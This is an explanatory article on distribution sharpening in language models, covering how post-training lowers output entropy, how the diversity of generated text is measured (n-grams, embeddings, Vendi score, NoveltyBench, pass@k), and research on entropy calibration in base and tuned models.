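# Distribution sharpening in language models: why output entropy falls after training and how this narrows generated text

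## Next-token probabilities, entropy and the stages of training

In distribution sharpening, a language model comes to put more of its probability on outputs it already favoured. This commonly accompanies post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a solver of mathematical problems. A sharpened model tends to give a good answer more reliably on the first try, but its repeated answers to the same question become more alike, which matters to anyone who wants ten different story ideas or a hundred attempts at a proof. Researchers have called the effect peakiness, mode collapse, entropy collapse and sharpening, but these terms do not all refer to the same quantity.

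### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the list, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. That procedure is sampling. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

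$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy.

Temperature is a setting of the sampling program. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises every next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

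$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w}p(w)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and a temperature below 1 sharpens it, without changing the model itself. At temperatures close to zero, the program takes the most likely token every time.

### Entropy, log loss and KL divergence

The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The outcome of a fair coin flip has one bit of surprise, and a certain event has zero. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of samples drawn from it.

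$$H(p)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{1}{p(v)}$$

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the model's average surprise at real text instead. If real text follows a distribution $q$, then

$$L(q,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log_2\frac{1}{p(v)}=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log_2\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The last quantity, the KL divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from using $p$ when the outcomes follow $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Many post-training methods include a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of that stage.

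A model might give three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sharpening, in its exact form, raises these to a power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. The final column assumes that real text still follows the original probabilities.

| Power | Equivalent temperature | Probabilities (rounded) | Entropy, bits | Log loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
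| 2 | 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.66 | 2.15 |

The ranking of the three tokens never changes, and no new option appears. Entropy falls while log loss rises, because the model now assigns the second and third tokens probabilities below their actual frequencies.

### One token and a whole answer

The table concerns a single token. A whole answer has an entropy too, and it equals the sum of the next-token entropies met along the way, averaged over the answers that the model would generate:

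$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_{t}H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Sharpening each token does not necessarily sharpen the whole answer by the same amount. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the contrary view a common misconception. For example, suppose a model opens its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.4 and then always stops, or opens with "Well" with probability 0.6 and continues in one of three equally likely ways. The four possible replies have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so "Yes" is the most likely reply although "Well" is the most likely first word.

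Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and rescaling them raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.57. Sampling token by token at temperature 0.5 cuts it to 0.31, because this sharpens the distribution over the first word without taking into account what follows. The entropy of the whole reply starts at 1.92 bits. Squaring reduces it to 1.66, but the lower temperature raises it slightly, to 1.99, because more of the probability moves onto the branch with several endings, even though no next-token distribution has become flatter.

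*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference between temperature sampling and the power distribution over whole answers to how each rescales probabilities. Temperature sampling divides by a new sum at every position, which depends on the tokens already chosen, while the power distribution divides by one constant. Average next-token entropy is therefore an imperfect guide to how concentrated a model's answers are.

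### The stages of training

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published their data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all the stages of their training.

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model to lower its log loss on each next token in a very large collection of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so excess certainty raises the loss. The result is called a base model, though the term is used loosely. Olmo 3 then goes through a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", in which its developers deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning. A comparison between "base" and post-trained versions may therefore start from a model that has already been trained on some text in the assistant's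 style.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example answers to prompts. It rewards only a high probability for the example answer. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.27 million such examples, and other language models wrote much of the reasoning in them.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one judged better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferences need not come from people. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000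 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy generates its own answers to a set of prompts, and an automatic check decides the reward. For a mathematics problem in Olmo 3, the check returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. Olmo 3's full set has about 105,000 prompts, including general chat prompts, for which another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1.

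This order is common but not universal. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares open models before and after post-training, including Apertus and a version of Olmo 3. Apertus's developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, while the Olmo 3 version skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Such variants help separate the effect of one stage from those of earlier stages.

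### Low entropy, overconfidence and sameness

Token entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, and low entropy is often desirable. For example, after "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on one token.

Overconfidence is a mismatch between those probabilities and what actually occurs. For whole texts, it means that the model's entropy is lower than its log loss on real text, as in the last row of the table, where average entropy is 0.66 bits and log loss is 2.15 bits. A model can be overconfident even when its output is quite random. For example, its next-token distributions might average 4 bits of entropy on fiction while its log loss on novelists' actual words averages 5 bits.

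A set of answers to the same prompt has low diversity of meaning when most of them make the same point or tell the same story. Token entropy can miss this entirely. A comment on the 2023 post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* recalls an OpenAI model that was trained too hard to produce positive sentiment and whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The commenter suggested that uncertainty about the next word could still be high along the way, much as a grandmaster facing a weak opponent has many good moves that all lead to victory. This was a thought experiment, without entropy measurements from that model.

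Ettinger and colleagues found that the reasoning model Olmo 3 had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, yet higher pass@k on competition mathematics, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Adding diversity at the token level rarely leads to more diverse reasoning strategies, according to earlier work summarised in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026). In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two early interventions, one through the loss and the other through the reward, raised the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter model during training, but neither improved final accuracy. This result covers only one model and two interventions, and the paper leaves open whether other ways of raising entropy would help.

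### From peakiness to sharpening

In an early example from machine translation, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English system by reinforcement learning for *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The system's average next-token entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while its translation score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. In a simulation that gave every token the same reward, and so provided no information about quality, a single training step still lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. The researchers suspected that this "peakiness effect" explained much of the reported progress in the field. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested this by deliberately varying peakiness and found that gains in translation score did not depend on it.

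The narrowing of model outputs drew wider attention with the arrival of chatbots. On 8 November 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* for Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that follows instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied in nearly the same words each time that there is no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

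Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if training had only lowered the temperature. At 1.4 the text changed little, and at 1.9 it became nonsense. Exact sharpening would also have preserved davinci's ranking of the random numbers, but text-davinci-002's ranking seemed unrelated to it, though davinci was probably not the model from which text-davinci-002 was trained.

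The post's title originally blamed RLHF, but janus soon acknowledged that this was wrong, because OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tested text-davinci-003, which did undergo RLHF, and did not find the fixation on 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the higher entropy. Four prompts asking for random numbers are weak evidence about stories or poems, and a commenter replied that text-davinci-003 was strikingly narrow in verse.

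The term "mode collapse" came from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator whose output can shrink to a few repetitive patterns. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) brought the term into the academic literature on language models with a study of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the most repetitive and kept using names such as Amara and Rachel regardless of the kind of author specified in the prompt.

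"Sharpening" entered with a more favourable meaning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, used it for any process that tilts a model towards responses of which the model is already more certain, and asked when this draws out knowledge that ordinary sampling leaves hidden. Their simplest measure of certainty is the log-probability of the whole response under the base model. Maximising that reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has a known solution:

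$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\right)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

This is the power rule again, now acting on whole answers, and $\beta=1$ gives exactly the squaring of the earlier example.

Later authors use "sharpening" in the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, keep close to the power rule and contrast sharpening with learning from a task reward, which can favour a correct answer to which the base model gave a low probability. Matrenok and colleagues use the term for gains that come from concentrating on solutions the model can already find easily, while reducing the range of problems it solves over many attempts. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*,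 extend this usage to agents that call tools over several turns, and note that SFT and DPO also sharpen a model. In this broader sense, a post-trained model can count as sharpened even if raising the base model's probabilities to a single power could not reproduce the post-trained model's probabilities.

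## How the diversity of outputs is measured

Some measures of diversity use the probabilities a model assigns as it writes, which are available only if the developer exposes them. Others use a batch of finished answers to the same prompt. Anyone can collect such a batch, but comparing the answers requires a rule for when two of them count as the same, and much of the disagreement between measures comes from differences in that rule.

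### Entropy and the branching factor

Average token entropy is the mean entropy of the next-token distributions along a set of sampled answers. Raising 2 to the power of an entropy in bits converts it into a number of options, called the branching factor. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this quantity from earlier work and describes it as the effective number of plausible next steps. The earlier example distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a branching factor of 2.8, and sharpening it with a power of 4 reduces this to 1.6.

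Branching factors multiply across tokens, so even a small one can produce many different long texts. With an average branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token answer has as much variety as a uniform choice among about 83 million texts ($1.2^{100}$), but all of them may make the same point. Answers can also differ in meaning when the average entropy is very low. Suppose a 200-token answer opens with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and the opening word determines the rest. The average entropy is only 0.005 bits per token, yet the two possible answers contradict each other.

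### Distinct word sequences

The simplest measures of finished text count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a batch by the total number. This ratio tends to fall as answers get longer, because common phrases recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is a correction for this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compute it from the number $U$ of different n-grams, the total number $N$ and the vocabulary size $V$:

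$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{N}\right]}$$

The denominator is the average number of different items in $N$ random draws from $V$ equally likely options. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this average is about 995 for 1,000 draws but only about 63,200 for 100,000 draws. The final score is the average of the scores for $n$ from 1 to 5.

Self-BLEU compares each answer in a batch with the others using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures n-gram overlap between texts. High overlap means low diversity, so researchers often subtract the result from 1.

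Counting n-grams takes little compute and needs no second model, but a paraphrase counts as new text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) illustrates this with two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In the first set, one sentence says the couple leaves the dog behind, and another is about the dog's enjoyment. The second set mostly repeats, in different word orders, that the couple walks the dog in the park. Yet the repetitive set gets the higher diversity score when diversity is measured as 1 minus self-BLEU (0.593 against 0.486).

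### Embedding distance and contradiction

A sentence encoder is a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. For $K$ answers with embeddings $\mathbf e_i$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D_{\text{emb}}=\binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\big[1-\cos(\mathbf e_i,\mathbf e_j)\big]$$

Embedding distance is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Paraphrases increase it only slightly. On story prompts, for example, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Olmo 3 reasoning model had a much higher EAD than its base model (0.80 against 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54). Part of the gap in EAD may come from repetition within single stories, because EAD pools all the n-grams in a batch.

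Diversity scores based on embeddings depend on the encoder, and two texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they disagree. Encoders also accept only a limited number of tokens, so a comparison of long stories may cover only their openings.

Scores based on natural language inference (NLI) are meant to detect disagreement. An NLI classifier estimates the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment and average the two directions to get $s_{ij}$. The diversity of the batch is then

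$$D_{\text{NLI}}=\binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\big[1-s_{ij}\big]$$

A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means that they neither imply nor contradict one another, and anything above 1 means that contradictions predominate. Because the classifiers learn from single sentences, the researchers pair the sentences of longer answers by position, which can mismatch sentences when two answers make the same points in a different order. A high score may reflect either several defensible positions on a contested question or an incoherent model, and Karouzos and colleagues could not distinguish the two.

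### The Vendi score

An average distance does not tell a reader how many different answers there are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of different items. Let $S$ be an $n\times n$ table of the similarities between $n$ answers, with 1 for identical answers, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $S/n$, which sum to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

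$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

Take four outputs that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{S}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is $\ln 2$, so the Vendi score is 2. If the two pairs had a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the nonzero eigenvalues would be ¾ and ¼ and the score would fall to 1.75. Three copies of one answer plus one unrelated answer give exactly the same score, so a fractional score can come from partial similarity or from unequal groups.

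*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula by adding a parameter $q$, called the order. Setting $q=1$ gives the version above. Low orders give rare items more weight, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the batch with three copies, the score approaches 2 as $q$ approaches 0 and is 1.33 at infinite order.

The user chooses the similarity function for the Vendi score, which can be based on n-gram overlap, embeddings or other measures. When a study uses the same embeddings to compute both the Vendi score and the mean distance between outputs, as Karouzos and colleagues do, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

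### Grouping answers by meaning

A more direct method groups answers that have the same meaning and counts the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses this method on 100 hand-picked prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers belong to different groups only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore belong to the same group.

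The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining 100 was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. The program compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The benchmark's first score, distinct$_k$, is the number of groups among $k$ answers. It does not depend on group sizes, so ten answers made up of copies of two score 2 whether they split nine to one or five to five. If the two groups were unrelated, the Vendi scores for these splits would be 1.38 and 2.

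The second score, utility$_k$, also depends on quality. It models a user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time, so answer $i$ gets the weight $w_i=0.8^{\,i-1}$, and the score is a weighted average:

$$\text{utility}_k=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Both sums run over the $k$ answers. Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is a reward model's estimate of the answer's quality, from 1 to 10. A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

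Among the 20 models in the original comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, with a utility of 2.36. The small Llama 3.2 1B produced the most distinct answers, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B produced fewer distinct answers, 5.66, but they were better, and its utility was 4.63. For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 hand-picked prompts. Because they all came from one institution, they consider the variety in their answers roughly a lower bound for people in general. The benchmark does not show how much variety users want, and a person asking which car to buy may prefer a consistent recommendation.

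### pass@k

For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers often ask whether repeated attempts eventually succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability $r$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-r)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over problems. The measure dates from a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues. Its counterpart for graded rewards is max@k, which Matrenok and colleagues define as the expected best reward among $k$ answers.

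In practice $r$ is unknown. The standard estimator draws $n\ge k$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ contains at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Replacing $r$ with $c/n$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, with one correct answer out of ten and $k=5$, the unbiased estimate is 0.50 and the simple one is 0.41.

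The choice of $k$ can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A solves two problems with probabilities 0.9 and 0, and model B solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.05.

| $k$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

Model A is far more reliable on one attempt, but further attempts never help it with the second problem, so Model B overtakes it at $k=5$. For this reason, researchers debating what reinforcement learning adds to reasoning often use pass@k at large $k$. Matrenok and colleagues interpret gains that persist at large $k$ as broader coverage, but not as proof of strategies that the base model lacked.

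Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. A hundred copies of one correct proof score the same as a hundred different correct proofs, and a model can succeed by guessing on questions with few possible answers.

### Holding quality fixed

Errors add variety, so a model that stops making them will usually look less diverse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala show how strongly bad text can affect diversity scores. They started with sets of four sentences by GPT-4-turbo, then replaced some sentences with paraphrases, shuffled the words, or asked the model for nonsense. In the table, higher scores always mean more diversity.

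| Set of sentences | 1 − self-BLEU (3-grams), % | Distinct 4-grams, % | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 |
| Two of four are paraphrases of a third | 63.3 | 89.9 | 17.5 |
| Words shuffled | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 |
| Nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 |

The paraphrases lowered all three scores, but the embedding score fell by the largest proportion. Shuffling the words raised the n-gram scores almost to their maximum but barely changed the embedding score. Fluent nonsense raised the embedding score by more than half, so researchers who use embeddings still need to check quality.

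To avoid counting errors as useful variety, researchers can measure diversity over all answers and again over only the correct ones. On the coding test HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model had an embedding distance of 0.411 across all its outputs but only 0.123 across the correct ones. Most of its apparent variety came from failed programs. The second measurement includes only problems with at least two correct answers, so a weak model may be judged on easier problems than a strong one.

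Banayeeanzade and colleagues define validity and diversity separately. Validity is the total probability a model gives to valid answers. Diversity is the exponential of the entropy among valid answers, divided by the number of valid answers that exist. Suppose a model asked to name one of the seven continents gives 45% of its probability to Asia, 45% to Africa, and the rest to invalid answers. Its validity is 0.9 and its diversity is 2/7, or about 0.29. The diversity measure assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable, and calculating it exactly requires a complete list of them, which is impossible to write for a task like writing short stories.

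### Temperature, length and number of samples

Sampling settings can shift all of these scores. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the temperature of the Olmo 3 base model from 1.0 to 0.6, EAD fell by 18% on average, embedding distance by 11% and NLI diversity by 3%. They also raised top-p, the share of probability the sampler keeps when it discards unlikely tokens, from 0.7 to 0.95. Raising top-p tends to increase diversity, so these figures probably understate the effect of temperature alone. NoveltyBench samples at temperature 1, so its scores are not directly comparable with results at 0.6.

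Length is harder to rule out as an explanation for differences in measured diversity. Averaged over 13 models, answers to school mathematics problems were 137 words long and had an embedding distance of 0.128. Answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were 142 words long and had an embedding distance of 0.262. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that length does not explain their diversity ranking. But they compared tasks, and a difference in length between two models on the same task could still affect the measurement.

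The number of samples limits any count of groups. A model that chooses evenly among 10 ideas produces an average of 4.1 different ones in five answers, and one that chooses evenly among 100 produces 4.9. With 20 answers, the averages are 8.8 and 18.2. Small batches can therefore hide a tenfold difference in the number of ideas. Mean pairwise distance does not grow with the number of answers in this way, but it does not estimate how many ideas remain unseen.

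### Agreement with human judgement

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for embeddings. Three people grouped one-sentence scientific hypotheses by meaning, in ten batches of 20, without knowing who or what had written them. Across the batches, the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.92 with both an embedding distance and the Vendi score (1 would mean the same ranking), but only 0.39 with distinct two-word sequences. Ten batches is a small sample, and two of them, both from a single model, were easy to rank because they averaged 1.83 groups, while every other condition averaged at least 7.17.

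Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested on a larger scale whether 12 measures could identify the more diverse of two sentence sets, using GPT-4o's choices as the reference labels. On their main dataset, the Vendi score with embeddings (orders 0.5 and 1) matched these labels in 73–81% of cases, while self-BLEU was close to chance. On a second dataset, in which the sentences explain why a statement is absurd, both measures matched the labels in about 77% of cases. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs, all of high quality, but agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-4o was also instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, which puts self-BLEU at a disadvantage on the low-quality sets.

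Evidence on longer creative text is more mixed. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports strong correlations with human ratings for both word-overlap and embedding measures. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), diversity scores from a language-model judge, embeddings and n-grams correlated with one another at only 0.55 to 0.67. The n-gram scores were already near their maximum at the second or third of the judge's five levels, so they could not separate moderately diverse batches from very diverse ones.

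Human ratings of diversity are an imperfect standard. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories from three training methods. They rated one method's stories as relatively less diverse than the automatic measure did. Those stories averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and the paper suggests that raters hesitate to call bad stories diverse even when the stories differ.

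Some studies use temperature instead of ratings, assuming that a higher temperature means more diversity. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) found a strong correlation between temperature and human rankings, although its raters tended to ignore identical openings that affected the automatic score. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) rejects temperature as a label for meaningful creative variety. Its measure is based on how unlikely each answer is under a base model, given the earlier answers. On sets with human-based labels, this measure was 3.7% to 21% less accurate than sentence embeddings.

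## Whether models are overconfident before and after post-training

Diversity scores only compare a model's answers with one another, so testing for overconfidence also requires an outside reference, either human text for whole passages or correct answers for questions. On whole passages, base models tend to have too much entropy, contrary to the common claim that they are overconfident, and the excess grows as they write. Post-training lowers the entropy, and in some large models it lowers it too much.

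### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy calibrated when its average surprise at its own text equals its average surprise at human text. With $p$ for the model and $q$ for human writers, averaged over prompts $x$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

If a model's entropy is higher than its log loss, the model is underconfident and its text tends towards incoherence. If its entropy is lower than its log loss, the model is overconfident and its text tends towards repetition.

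A perfect model of human text would meet this condition, but a very bad one can too. A program that draws each word at random according to its frequency in English writes nonsense, but its average log loss is the same on its own output as on a newspaper. Researchers therefore have to report log loss alongside calibration.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) introduced the measure and applied it to four models of the time. All four had higher entropy on their own text than log loss on human text. The gap was widest for GPT-2, which had an entropy of 5.9 bits per token and a log loss of 4.6. These correspond to branching factors of 61.2 and 23.7 plausible next tokens.

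A low log loss does little to prevent this. Braverman and colleagues use the example of a model that imitates human text perfectly, except that at each step it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is one in a thousand and the texts are 1,000 tokens long, about 63% of the texts switch to random words before they end, and 37% of all the tokens are random. On human text, though, the flaw raises the model's log loss by less than 0.002 bits per token, because human text never makes the switch.

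### Base models grow less certain as they write

Cao, Valiant and Liang repeated the measurement in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), using 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a human text and had it generate up to 1,024 more. The texts were 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories from an online writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming contest problems. For the stories and programs, they also gave the model the writing prompt or the problem.

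At each position, the researchers compared the models' entropy during generation to their log loss on the human version of the text. Log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text, while entropy started near the log loss and then climbed. On Wikipedia and fiction, entropy climbed about as fast in the large models as in the small ones, but on code it climbed more slowly in larger models.

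The usual explanation is error accumulation. A model predicts each token from human text during pretraining, but from its own output during generation. A slightly odd token creates a context unlike the training data, which makes the next prediction less certain and another odd token more likely.

Samples from Qwen2.5-14B illustrate both kinds of miscalibration. Its lowest-entropy Wikipedia continuations included a long list of storm names and what looks like a memorised article about an episode of *The Office*. Continuations at about 3.7 bits per token read like ordinary encyclopedia prose but were not always accurate. Above 7 bits per token, the text became unrelated words and then stray symbols. An automatic score of similarity to human text also fell at both extremes.

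### Why larger models improve slowly

To explain the weak effect of size, Cao and colleagues analyse a very simple generator that has learned from $m$ tokens. It writes normally until it happens to produce a token that it saw only once in training. From then on, it draws from a distribution with $C$ more bits of entropy. If the chance of producing such a rare token is a small number $d$ at each step, then

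$$H_t\approx H_0+d\,t\,C$$

where $H_0$ is the normal entropy and $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$. The excess summed over a text grows with the square of its length, so a text twice as long has about four times the total excess.

More training data makes $d$ smaller, but new data also brings new rare tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has probability proportional to $1/i^{a}$. Under this law, $d$ shrinks in proportion to $m^{1/a-1}$. When $a$ is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero and extra data barely helps. Code has fewer rare tokens and a steeper power law.

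The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve to the measured gap between entropy and log loss, using model size in place of $m$:

| Text | Power-law exponent $a$ | Predicted scaling exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

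With an exponent of −0.10, doubling the data reduces the calibration error by only 7%. Reducing the error tenfold would take $10^{10}$ times as much data, which is infeasible. With the newer families' exponent of −0.13, it would take about 50 million times as much, and for code only about a thousand times as much.

The predictions have the right order of magnitude, but three datasets are too few to establish that word frequencies determine the rate of improvement. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires $a$ to be above 1, so the Wikipedia prediction is best read as no improvement. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers added a midtraining stage with cleaner and less varied text. They could not check this because only Pythia's training details are public.

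### What lower temperature and instruction tuning change

If even the largest base models drift, we need to explain why chatbots can write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues compared each base model at temperature 1 with the same model at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95, and with its instruction-tuned version. Pythia has no tuned version, so this comparison covers three families.

Lowering the temperature reduced entropy and raised log loss, and the two became equal at a similar temperature for small and large models. Instruction tuning generally had the same effects, but their size varied much more. In the Qwen2.5 family, entropy fell more and log loss rose more in larger models. The largest tuned models ended with entropy below their log loss, which makes them overconfident in the strict sense.

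The pattern differs by model family. Llama 2 did not show the same trend with size, and in Llama 3 tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead of reducing it. The researchers suspect a fault in the configuration of Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that result may not be real. They also did not control how the developers tuned the models, so it remains unclear which part of post-training changes calibration.

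A tuned model can therefore become well calibrated while getting worse at predicting human writing, because its entropy falls and its log loss rises until the two match. The paper calls this a loss of diversity, meaning higher log loss on human text. It did not count how many different stories or arguments the models produced. The test also used continuations of human documents, which tuned models do not usually write.

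### Calibration without a higher log loss

The trade-off is not inevitable in theory. Braverman and colleagues apply the power rule to whole texts, $p_\alpha(y)=p(y)^{1+\alpha}/Z_\alpha$, and choose the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Leaving out the prompt, that log loss is

$$L(\alpha)=-(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)]+\log Z_\alpha$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

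$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\alpha}[\log p(y)]$$

The original model then assigns the same average log probability to human texts and to texts from the adjusted model. Since $\log p_\alpha(y)$ is $(1+\alpha)\log p(y)$ minus a constant, the adjusted model also assigns both the same average log probability, which makes it entropy calibrated. Its log loss cannot be higher than the original model's, because $\alpha=0$, which gives the original model, was one of the options.

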